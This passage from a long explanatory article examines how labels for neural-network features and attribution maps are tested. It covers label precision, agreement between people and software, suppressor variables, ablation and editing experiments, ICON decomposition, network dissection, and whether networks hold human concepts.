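| Dog | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Animal | 3/6 | 3/3 |

If a unit responds to pets, both precision and recall are needed to pick the label "pet", because "dog" would have the same recall and "animal" the same precision. (In the paper the two terms are swapped, because it treats the label as a prediction of the activation.) A common test is to show people the images that activate the unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. This measures only precision, and only for those images, so "animal" would pass.

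Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, checked labels on images without the concept as well. They used the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier, each of which gives one value for the whole image. Software had labelled the neurons using about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. For each label, the researchers collected images with and without the concept from Google Images and counted how many activated the neuron at all. The last column of the table adds a calculation of the precision if one image in ten shows the concept:

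| Label | Active on images with the concept | Active on images without it | Precision if 10% of images show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 11% |
| Buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 22% |
| Skyscraper, one neuron | 99.4% | 54.9% | 17% |
| Skyscraper, four neurons together | 80.6% | 13.1% | 41% |

The neuron for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a main road, has excellent recall. But it also responds to most other images, so its activity raises the chance that an image contains a central reservation only from 10% to 11%. Requiring four neurons to be active at once identifies skyscrapers much more precisely, but misses about a fifth of them.

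A higher threshold also reduces false alarms. If only values above 40% of the neuron's maximum count as active, the "central reservation" neuron is active on 19.7% of images without one. Dalal and colleagues propose giving users such figures as error margins. They tested the margins on a second image collection, where the figure for this neuron fell to 14.9%, but the figure for "buffet" rose from 3.7% to 9.5%. The paper concludes that the margins hold overall, but its test included only labels that had already done significantly better on the second collection, which makes the margins look more reliable than they are.

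Many published methods for scoring labels fail to detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them by making correct labels narrower or broader, which should lower the score. Only five passed. Correlation across all images was one of the five, but AUC, which measures how often an image with the concept activates the channel more than an image without it, failed. The labels chosen by Bouanani and colleagues' method had an average AUC of up to 0.90 against random pictures. However, the correlation between a feature's activity and how well its label fitted each image was at most about 0.26, so the labels left most of the features' behaviour unexplained.

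### Does agreement with people make a label right?

Several recent papers defend automatic labelling by showing that people give similar answers. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's work on features of a language model and made the same predictions in 97.3% of cases. Scores based on these predictions had a correlation of 0.74. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a language model's scores for image features also correlate with people's scores. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated interpretations without seeing the software's scores. One agreed with the software on 38 of 40 decisions about whether an interpretation was plausible, and the other agreed on 37.

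Using a model's labels can change a study's result even when the model's agreement with people is high. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies image generators, a vision-language model agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other in four of five experiments. Yet with the model's labels in place of the annotators', one effect shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

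A more basic problem is that people and software can make the same mistake. Someone who saw only the strongest images for the spider web feature would probably have written "spider" too. Vision-language models learn from captions that people wrote, so they are likely to pick up people's habit of naming the spider and not the web. If people read maps by comparing them with what they would have drawn, software trained on their descriptions may share their expectations.

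Suppose a person and a program each name 70% of features correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 49% of features, and they agree on a wrong name for at most 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. At least 49 / 58 ≈ 84% of the names they agree on are therefore correct, so agreement is useful evidence. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every name but only 70% are correct, so agreement adds nothing. The studies above measure how often people and software agree, but not how independent their errors are.

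Fluent explanations may also make people less cautious. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) found in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that people felt they understood visualisations better, and trusted them more, when a language model explained them in writing. These are perceptions, and people can also become more confident in a wrong reading. The gain was largest for participants with the least experience of such visualisations, who are probably also the least able to notice a mistake.

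*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) recommends treating automatic labels as hypotheses, since nobody has a list of correct answers for individual features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match features to concepts that people have already annotated in images, instead of asking people for their opinion of a label. They then check each match with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature matched to "red wing" stays the same when only the wing's colour changes, the label is wrong, even if many people and programs would have chosen it.

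## How can a named concept be tested?

A sentence such as "the network recognises the disease by the bright background" can express two claims. One is about the model, that the background affects the network's answer. The other is about the world, that the background has something to do with the disease. People easily confuse the two, especially in medicine and science, where they hope to discover something new by using a network. But either claim can be true while the other is false, so they need different tests.

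### A feature that matters but predicts nothing

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show how the claims come apart, using pairs of features of which one carries only noise. Here is a version of their example with photographs. Suppose a disease makes a spot on the skin brighter, and a network measures two things:

- Feature 1, the brightness of the spot = disease + lighting
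- Feature 2, the brightness of the background = lighting

The network subtracts feature 2 from feature 1, which leaves exactly the disease. Disease is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and lighting is 0 in a dim room and 2 in a bright one:

| Patient and room | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, dim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sick, bright | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy, dim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
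| Healthy, bright | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Half of the patients in each group sat in a bright room, so the background alone can't be used to tell who is sick. But the network still has to subtract it, because otherwise a healthy patient in a bright room would look sicker than a sick patient in a dim one. Statisticians call a feature like the background (feature 2) a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves predictions even though it is not itself related to what is being predicted.

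Attribution methods give such features credit. In a gradient map that ignores signs, the spot and the background are equally bright. For the sick patient in the bright room, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the spot a score of 3 and the background a score of −2. Both maps describe the calculation correctly, but an observer could easily conclude that bright backgrounds are a sign of health. Haufe and colleagues write that other methods, including relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP, can also give such features credit. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the credit that several methods assign in a simple two-feature case, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods did poorly on test data with known answers.

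Real data contain suppressors too. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may use age to correct for this. In photographs of animals, the lighting, the weather or an object in front of the animal could also be suppressors. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using sex to judge applicants or removing its influence from other features, and knowing only that sex is "important" isn't enough to tell which.

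Current methods highlight features unrelated to the label, which Haufe and colleagues consider a basic fault. Whether it is one depends on what the user wants to know. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know about feature 2, while a doctor looking for signs of the disease would be better off if it weren't highlighted.

Removing the feature also has limits as a test. Setting feature 2 to zero changes the outputs to 1, 3, 0 and 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the network now calls the healthy patient in the bright room sick, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. This proves that the network uses the background, but not that the background is a sign of anything. Editing the background pixels changes the output, but turning up the lights in the room raises both features by the same amount and leaves the output the same.

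### Changing the image

A researcher can test a claim about the model by removing the concept from an image, adding it to another image, or replacing it with something similar. Removing the concept shows whether the network's answer depended on it in that image, while adding it shows whether it can produce the same answer in an image that lacked it. Removing the copyright tag from a horse image made the horse classifier fail, and adding the tag to a car image made it classify the car as a horse, so the tag passed both tests.

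Neither edit shows which name is right, because the tag's letters, its pale colour and its position all come and go together. For that, one has to find edits for which rival readings predict different results. Suppose three people describe the cue as copyright text, as pale marks in the lower left corner, and as pale marks anywhere. Two replacements would tell their readings apart:

| Edit to a horse photograph | Copyright text | Pale marks in the corner | Pale marks anywhere |
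|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the letters with random pale strokes | Score falls | Score stays | Score stays |
| Move the tag to the top of the image | Score stays | Score falls | Score stays |

Each of the three interpretations predicts a different pair of results. If the score falls in both cases, all three are wrong, and the network may rely on real letters in that corner.

How the researcher makes the edit also matters. The easiest way to remove a beak is to paint a black rectangle over it, but ordinary training photographs probably include no birds with black rectangles on their faces. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing beak or the sharp-cornered rectangle. A mask that follows the beak's outline avoids the corners, but the network could still detect the beak's shape from the mask. Swapping random patches as a control, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their X-rays, shows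 how much the output changes just because an edit looks unusual. An image generator can fill the gap more naturally, but it may add new cues.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the problem by using computer-generated birds. Each bird combines one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 sets of wings, 4 sets of feet and 9 tails, which gives 2,592 possible birds. Fifty of these, chosen at random, serve as species. The data set has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. Software can redraw any scene without the beak, leaving no hole where it was.

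A bird without a beak would still be a new kind of image for a network trained only on complete birds, so the training images include birds with missing parts. The network learns to divide its score equally among all species that match the remaining parts. If three species match a bird without a tail, the correct score is one third for each. A fall in the score after the tail is removed therefore reflects the lost information rather than the novelty of the image.

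Hesse and colleagues use the size of this fall as the true importance of a part and compare it with the importance that an explanation assigns. They did this for 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. They acknowledge that removing one part at a time is a simplification, because it treats the network as if it processed each part separately. Suppose the network can identify a species from its beak and tail, or from its beak and wings. It would still be certain if only the tail or only the wings were removed, so both would look unimportant, although removing both would leave it unsure.

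The FunnyBirds test also works only on whole parts, so its results can support the name "beak" but not "yellow" or "curved". A hospital could not use it to check a network that reads X-rays, because its images are all cartoon birds. FunnyBirds is more useful for finding out which explanation methods are reliable than for testing one interpretation of a particular network.

### Switching off parts of the network

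Researchers can also test a concept by changing the network instead of the image. Achtibat and colleagues did this with an ImageNet photograph of a safe. The attribution map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. They looked for the channels of one late layer that were most relevant within that band. They then set the output of the top 20 to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes.

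The channels helped the network recognise the safe but did not decide the answer. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network also relied on legitimate features and would work properly on safes without watermarks. The test supports this conclusion for this photograph, but other photographs of safes may contain fewer legitimate clues. Without the test, a viewer who saw the bright band on the map might have thought that the network recognised safes only by their watermarks.

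Switching off a channel can show whether the network relies on it, but not whether its name is correct. The images that most strongly activated these channels suggested the name "white strokes", while the images in which the channels were most relevant suggested "written characters". Switching the channels off should have the same result whichever name is correct, so the experiment cannot show which one is.

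A channel may also have other uses. One of the 20 is the channel that also responds to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so Achtibat and colleagues warn against deleting it altogether. A score may therefore fall because the network lost one of these other uses rather than the concept. If the score doesn't fall, the concept may still be present in channels that are still on, as happened with redness in the skin cancer network that Dreyer and colleagues tried to repair.

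### Measuring the world

To test the claim about the world, researchers have to measure the things in the pictures independently of the network. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) did this with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neural networks can tell a person's sex from these photographs better than chance, but ophthalmologists do not know how to.

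The team used 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes to train and evaluate a network. On new photographs, it ranked a random male eye as more male than a random female eye about 66% of the time for one source and 73% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Guided Grad-CAM maps mainly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The team also used software to alter photographs until the network scored them as more male or more female. The male versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and their discs had sharper edges.

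Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, so the maps might have shown vessels and discs whatever the network had learned. This would be a serious problem if the maps were the evidence, but Delavari and colleagues treated them only as inspiration. They wrote down 14 specific differences that they expected to find between male and female eyes, and measured all of them on 100 photographs that the network had played no part in choosing. They then measured those that reached significance on another 400:

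| Expected in male eyes | Found in 100 images? | Confirmed in 400 more? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker area around the optic disc | Yes | Yes |
| More of the upper quadrant on the temple side covered by vessels | Yes | Yes |
| More branching points in the vessels | Yes | Yes |
| More vessel branches | Yes | Yes |
| Greater total length of branches | Yes | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | Yes | No |
| More vessels in the lower quadrant on the temple side | Yes | No |
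| More vessels in the macula, the central area of the retina | Yes | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the centre | Yes | No |
| Brighter optic disc | No | – |
| Sharper edge of the optic disc | No | – |
| More vessels in the retina as a whole | No | – |
| More vessels in the upper quadrant on the nose side | No | – |
| More vessels in the lower quadrant on the nose side | No | – |

Testing 14 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.7 false positives on average, so the nine early successes on 100 images were unlikely to be due to chance alone. But four of the nine failed on the larger set, where the team also corrected for testing several hypotheses at once.

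The five confirmed differences are not independent, because a vessel network with more branches will usually also have more branching points and a greater total length. The 500 photographs also seem to come from only 367 patients. A person's two eyes tend to be alike, so the photographs are somewhat weaker evidence than 500 from different people would be.

People could be taught to recognize the differences. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical experience tried to pick the male eye from pairs of photographs. Both groups were right about 52% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, both reached about 66%, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024).

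These results support the claim that the features are related to sex, but they do not show that the network used them. Men's eyes could have more vessel branches while the network relied on something else in the same area, such as the colour of the vessels. One test would be to darken the area around the disc in a photograph and see whether the network's answer moved towards "male". The software-altered photographs give some evidence of this kind for the vessels, but people had to judge by eye what the software had changed.

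A concept can also be related to the label indirectly. If the men in a collection were older than the women, any sign of age would look like a sign of sex. Age did not differ significantly between the sexes in the 500 photographs, but the records did not include ethnicity. In later work on people with diabetic eye disease, the team matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*.

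### Explanations that can fail

The retinal study worked because each hypothesis could have turned out to be false. Ruhr University Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022) describes a framework by David Schuhmacher and colleagues that requires this of any explanation. They define an explanation as a hypothesis that connects a model's map with the physical sample behind the image and that a further experiment on the sample could refute.

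The team tried this with tissue from the bowel. They trained a network on infrared microscope images that had only the labels "cancer" and "cancer-free". The network produced a map as part of its calculation, and training rewarded it for activity in images with cancer and penalised activity in images without. Their hypothesis was that the active areas were tumour and the tissue associated with it. Infrared imaging leaves the tissue unchanged, so they could afterwards stain the same slices with dyes that make tumours visible. A pathologist outlined the tumour regions, and the team measured how well the map agreed with the outlines:

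Dice score = 2 × shared area / (area of the map + area of the outlines)

The score is 1 if the two areas are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. It was above 0.5 on all three slices. The active areas were consistently smaller than the outlines and lay within them, so a score of 0.5 would mean that the map covers only a third of the outlined tissue (2 × ⅓ / (⅓ + 1) = 0.5). The experiment is therefore better evidence that active areas are tumour than that the network finds all of the tumour. Three slices are also a small sample, and the staining can confirm the location but not which property of the tissue the network responds to. The network might respond to any chemical peculiarity of the tissue there.

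The staining adds information from outside the image. An expert looking at a map and the photograph beneath it can only check whether an interpretation seems plausible. The stained slice could have disproved the hypothesis, however plausible it seemed, by showing healthy tissue where the network was active.

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) make a more general philosophical case for such tests. Mosig had also worked on the pathology framework. The two argue that the outputs of explanation methods can contribute to scientific explanations, provided that the research process makes them testable. They compare untested readings to "just-so stories", accounts of how something came about that sound convincing but yield no new predictions. Scientists distrust such stories in other fields, and Boge and Mosig see no reason to lower the standard for AI.

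Boge and Mosig also acknowledge that experiments rarely refute a hypothesis outright. If the staining had disagreed with the map, the team could have blamed the staining, the pathologist's outlines or the alignment of the two images. Many scientific claims are also statistical, so a result they make unlikely does not refute them. They answer that tests can raise or lower confidence step by step, and that fields may reasonably set different thresholds. Particle physicists, for example, demand far stronger statistical evidence than most scientists, because they have so much data that chance effects are likely.

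*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, 2025) adds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. "The network looks at the head" is easy to vary because it fits almost any map of a bird, whether the network responds to the eye, the beak or a red stripe. "The network needs a red stripe behind the eye" is much more specific, and a single photograph with the stripe edited out could count against it.

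### Testing many concepts at once

All of these tests start with one suspected concept, but in practice there may be dozens, many of which occur together. A common check is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict each concept from the activations in a layer. If a network relies on a patient's sex, and sex is correlated with income in the data, the probe will also predict income from those activations, even if the network does not use income.

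Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose a method that makes the concepts compete. It needs a few hundred images that were not part of the training data, with labels for every candidate concept and for the outcome, which is what the network should predict. It then works as follows for each layer:

1. Software searches for a weighted combination of channels and a weighted combination of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. If H holds the activations and C the concepts and the outcome, it chooses weights u and v, each of length 1, that maximise the covariance of Hu and Cv.
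2. It subtracts this pair from the data and searches for the next, until a new pair would add less than 1% of the total.
3. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by their weights. The top concept receives all the variation it can explain, and each later one receives only what it adds to those before it.
4. It adds up each concept's shares over all pairs. Whatever remains is the unexplained share, so the total is always 100%.

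Suppose sex alone explains 40% of the variation in a combination of channels, income alone explains 15%, and the two together explain 42%. If sex has the larger weight, it receives the full 40% and income receives the remaining 2%. Testing one concept at a time would have given income 15%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a convention, because the data can't be used to determine which concept the shared 13% belongs to. They chose it to avoid false alarms.

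ICON was tested on simulated images for which the right answer was known. Of 100 candidate concepts, only 15 influenced the networks' activations. In the last layer before the output, ICON's average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, an ordinary regression did very slightly better than ICON. When the irrelevant concepts became more strongly correlated with relevant ones, a linear probe's importance scores for them rose to 8 to 12 times their previous values, while ICON's scores hardly changed.

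They also planted a shortcut in a collection of skin photographs by adding the circular frame of a microscope lens to some of the melanoma images. Across ten networks, as the proportion of training melanomas with the lens rose from 0% to 90%, the lens's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then tested the network trained without the lens on images in which the lens and melanoma appeared together more and more often. ICON always gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, but the linear probe gave it up to 12%. Networks with and without the shortcut both had traces of the lens in their early layers, since it was visible in the image, but it reached the output only in those that had learned the shortcut.

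Two brain-scan networks provided a test without planted features. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The fall supports ICON's attribution, although part of it may be due to the new sample being smaller.

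The other network estimated people's age from their scans. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in its output to actual age and less than 1% to the other 30 concepts together, while a linear probe ranked employment status, sex and income highly. A separate statistical test checked whether each of eight concepts had a link with the output that age and the other seven could not explain. It found one only for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, and not for the three that only the probe had flagged. This contrast is a little weaker than it sounds, because income (p = 0.011) and blood pressure (p = 0.0065) were not clearly irrelevant. They missed a threshold of 0.00625, which was low because of the number of tests.

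The unexplained share in the age network was about 22%. Tests of individual concepts don't provide such a figure, which is a sign that the list of concepts may be incomplete. But the figure doesn't show which concepts are missing, and it also includes any listed concept that the network encodes in a way a weighted sum cannot capture.

The competition can also hide a real shortcut. If a tag appears on nearly all images of a class and on few others, the tag and the outcome explain almost the same variation, which may then be attributed to the outcome. ICON can miss suppressors too. In the example with the skin spot, lighting would have a large share in the two measured features and none at the output, just like the lens in the network that had not learned to use it. Yet the network needed the background measurement to remove the effect of lighting. A concept can therefore have a small share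 at the output and still play a part in the calculation. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests.

### What each test checks

People interpret an attribution map in four steps, from "these pixels mattered" to "the model uses the concept in general". Saying that the concept is related to the label in the real world is a further claim.

| Test | What it checks | What it can miss |
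|---|---|---|
| Remove or cover the region | Whether the pixels mattered | Which property mattered; parts that can stand in for each other; side effects of an unnatural image |
| Add the concept to images of another class | Whether it can produce the answer by itself | Which of its properties did so; uses that depend on the surroundings |
| Replace one property and keep the rest | Which property mattered | Other properties that changed by accident |
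| Try lookalikes and unusual examples of the concept | Whether the property matches the named concept | Variants that nobody thought of |
| Switch off channels | Whether the network needs those channels | The right name for them; the same concept in other channels; their other uses |
| Repeat any of these edits on many varied images | Whether the model uses the concept in general | Kinds of image that are not in the sample |
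| Compare many concepts with ICON | Which listed concepts leave a trace in the output across a data set | Unlisted concepts; complex encodings; suppressors; shortcuts that nearly coincide with the label |
| Examine the physical sample, for example by staining it | Whether the highlighted place contains the named thing | Which property of the thing the network detects |
| Measure the concept on new images | Whether it is related to the label in the world | Whether the model uses it |

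## Does the network have the concept that people name?

To say that a network "recognises beds" may mean only that beds in photographs affect its answers, or it may mean that the network has something like the concept of a bed, stored somewhere among its channels. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about this stronger claim. If it is true, someone who reads an attribution map well discovers something already in the network. If it is false, the name "bed" may still be a useful approximation, or it may describe only what the observer sees in the picture.

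In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), Freiesleben names Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest supporters of the claim. In 2020 they argued that single channels of image networks store single concepts, and that the calculations between channels amount to logical reasoning with these concepts. A channel that detects cars, for example, combines others that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Their evidence came from activation maximisation, in which software keeps adjusting a picture until it activates a channel as strongly as possible.

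People still have to decide what such a picture shows. For one channel, three runs with slightly different settings produced pictures in which people can find cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. The picture may also be unlike anything the channel normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat the example of a channel that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. The "best" picture for this channel may be a plain grey square.

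### Matching channels with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judging of pictures with a measurement. They combined several image collections in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Their method treats each channel as follows:

1. Software runs all the images through the network and records the channel's activation at every position.
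2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. It enlarges the activations to the size of each image and keeps the area above the threshold.
4. It compares this area with the labelled area for every concept.
5. It gives the channel the best-matching label, provided the score is above 0.04.

If M is the channel's area in an image and L is the labelled area, the score is

overlap = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

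with both sums running over the images. As in ConEx's second filter, this is the shared area divided by the total.

Many channels matched concepts that nobody had taught the network. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) gives the example of a network that acquired a channel for aeroplanes while learning to recognise airfields and hangars.

With 1,197 labels to choose from, some channels will match one by luck. To control for this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contain the same information, and adjusting the next layer to compensate leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, so most of the original matches were not luck.

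The same experiment shows that a network can work nearly as well without such channels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, retrained the later layers of a scene classifier on mixed channels and, separately, on unmixed ones. Accuracy was 51.7% with the mixed channels and 51.9% with the unmixed ones.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with highlighted patches for each channel and said whether a label described most of the patches. For the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the software's labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of the software's labels and 82% of the human ones. The test covered only channels that people had already found interpretable (194 of the 256 in the last layer). Sometimes both labels seemed reasonable, as when the software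 called a channel "crosswalk" and a person had described it as "horizontal lines".

Retraining gives another reason to be cautious about the names people give to channels. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, a channel that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. They found that a channel's old and new concepts often had similar colours or textures. Perhaps this channel had always responded to something pale and streaky, and white dogs were only the most common example in the first set of images. But retraining also changes the channel itself, so this is a guess.

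### Two conditions for having a concept

Freiesleben proposes that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation:** the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or changing the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds numbers and the network can't do ordinary sums without it.

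Freiesleben argues that the channels found by network dissection do badly on both conditions. Even the best examples in the original paper overlap with their concepts by only about 0.3, and an overlap of 0.04 is enough to count as a match. Residual networks have the most matches of any network type, but in one such network only a small fraction of channels match any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel. Some concepts match many channels, up to 37 for "airplane".

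The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the channel's area and the labelled area are the same size, an overlap of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each lies inside the other. But scores are also low because the method keeps only the strongest 0.5% of a channel's activations. If sky fills 10% of all pixels, a channel whose marked area lies entirely on sky can score only about 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. For a small object, such as a lamp, that fills 0.5% of the pixels, a perfect channel could score 1, while marks placed at random would score about 0.0025. A score of 0.04 is therefore close to the maximum for sky but poor for the lamp, though still well above chance.

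Bau and colleagues defend the threshold by reporting that other values change the number of matches but not which networks have more of them. This justifies using the method to compare networks, but not calling a particular channel a lamp detector. Freiesleben's point about the unmatched concepts is weaker, because a network can sort scenes without learning everything on a list that people compiled.

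### What happens without the channel?

Network dissection measures only coactivation. To test what individual channels contribute, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched them off one at a time in a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*). Switching off a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Switching off a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

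Freiesleben is not persuaded, because the average loss for a class was only about 8% and the waterfall was an extreme case. Freiesleben therefore expects that removing all 37 aeroplane channels would make the residual network only slightly worse at detecting aeroplanes.

An 8% loss seems considerable for one channel among hundreds. The largest of 365 losses will often look impressive, but removing the waterfall channel did the most damage to waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, and chance is unlikely to explain why all three involve water.

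Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed channels in groups, adding at each step the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. On average, removing five channels lowered that accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels made almost no difference. The researchers chose the channels by their effect rather than their labels, and used a different network from the one with 37 aeroplane channels. The experiment therefore doesn't settle the aeroplane case, but it makes Freiesleben's prediction less likely.

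Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add general reasons to doubt that networks have the concepts people name. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and they use the same concepts for many different tasks. A classifier has a single task and doesn't need to communicate, so it can often rely on shortcuts. Many networks are also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Freiesleben and König argue that this forces a network to spread information out instead of relying on individual channels.

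When Bau and colleagues trained a network without dropout, they found fewer channels that matched objects and more that matched textures. This suggests that dropout does not prevent object channels from forming, although the result comes from only one type of network.

The evidence supports the argument about communication better. A network that Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained to write captions had many object channels, while networks that learned without human labels, for instance by putting shuffled pieces of a picture in order, had few. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour channels, presumably because its input contained no colour. The human concepts found in a network seem to depend a good deal on what its training required.

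### Making the claim testable

Leavitt and Morcos object less to any particular answer than to the vagueness of the question. They think that researchers rely too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and too little on falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims that an experiment could show to be wrong. They illustrate the difference with channels that respond to a specific feature, such as curves:

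| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Such channels are the foundation of how networks work | No result could count against it |
| Weak | If such channels matter, they should exist | They could exist without mattering |
| Average | If the network needs them for its best accuracy, switching them off should lower accuracy | A definite prediction, but with no rival to compare it with |
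| Strong | Switching off curve channels should lower accuracy on round objects, and more so for channels that respond more selectively to curves. If the network relies more on combinations of channels, removing a combination that stands for curves should do greater damage | Two rival explanations with different predictions |

"The network has the concept of a beak" belongs in the top row until somebody says what should happen if it is false.

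To test whether selective channels are necessary, Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty for channels that respond mainly to one class. The penalty did little harm to performance and sometimes improved it, so a network can recognise a class without a channel devoted to it. But a network trained without the penalty may still rely on such channels, as the network with the bed channel evidently did.

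More recent research reaches lower rows of the table, but not the last one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that studies which intervene in networks come closer to this standard, but rates their hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. According to the paper, a claim that could guide the repair of a network needs a stable part to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure.

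### Concepts spread over many channels

Many researchers would reply to Freiesleben that a network can store a concept across a group of channels. Freiesleben's conclusion is about single channels, so it doesn't rule this out. The two conditions also allow it, because the "part" of a model can be a combination of smaller parts.

This reply answers some of the objections well. Suppose ten channels each carry a tenth of the evidence for "wing", and the network needs at least 60% of that evidence to recognise a bird. It would still recognise the bird after losing any one channel, which leaves 90%, but would fail after losing five, which leaves 50%. Someone who removed each channel separately might therefore conclude that none of them matters, although the network needs the group. Thirty-seven channels for aeroplanes would not be surprising either, especially if they respond to different parts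 or views.

However, searching combinations of channels also makes it easier to find a concept that isn't there. A layer with 256 channels has countless combinations, so, as with concept vectors, a match on the images used to find a combination is weak evidence. The combination should also respond to new examples of the concept, and removing it should hurt the network's performance more than removing a random combination of the same size.

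The most convincing case comes from networks that generate pictures. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) discusses in detail a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues found groups of channels that matched trees in the generated pictures. The more of these channels they switched off, the fewer trees the network drew. The channels therefore coactivated with trees and also played a functional role in drawing them. Freiesleben praises the study, as do Leavitt and Morcos. But classifiers may not contain anything as complete, because they only need enough evidence to choose a label, whereas a generator has to produce the whole tree.

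Finding the right group doesn't show which name is correct for it. Freiesleben overstates Räz's confidence by saying that Räz finds the evidence for concepts in single channels compelling. Räz thinks networks learn something about how concepts are related, such as that aeroplanes are found in hangars, but calls the detection of individual concepts unreliable and traces this to two old problems in philosophy.

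The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument is that the best explanation on a list may still be false if the true one is not on the list. Network dissection has this problem because it can only choose among its 1,197 labels. W. V. O. Quine argued that pointing at something never fully determines what a word refers to. Where people see an aeroplane, Räz writes, a network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars", and both descriptions fit the same region of the same photographs.

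Räz recommends looking for the same concept with several methods that work differently, such as activation maximisation and concept vectors, and being more confident if they agree. This helps guard against errors peculiar to one method, such as an odd result from adjusting a picture. It helps less with Quine's problem, because a person still has to interpret the examples or pictures that each method uses, and both "aeroplane" and "shiny tube" may fit all of them. Räz also suggests using artificial images labelled by part and texture as well as class, which would give researchers more control over what the examples have in common.

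### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge takes a position between the believers and the sceptics. He argues that, even on a modest definition, having a concept means being able to combine it with others, revise it, and use it in different kinds of task. Alex, a parrot studied by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, could say in what respect two objects were the same or different, such as colour or shape, even when the objects were new to the parrot. The best explanation seems to be that Alex had several connected concepts.

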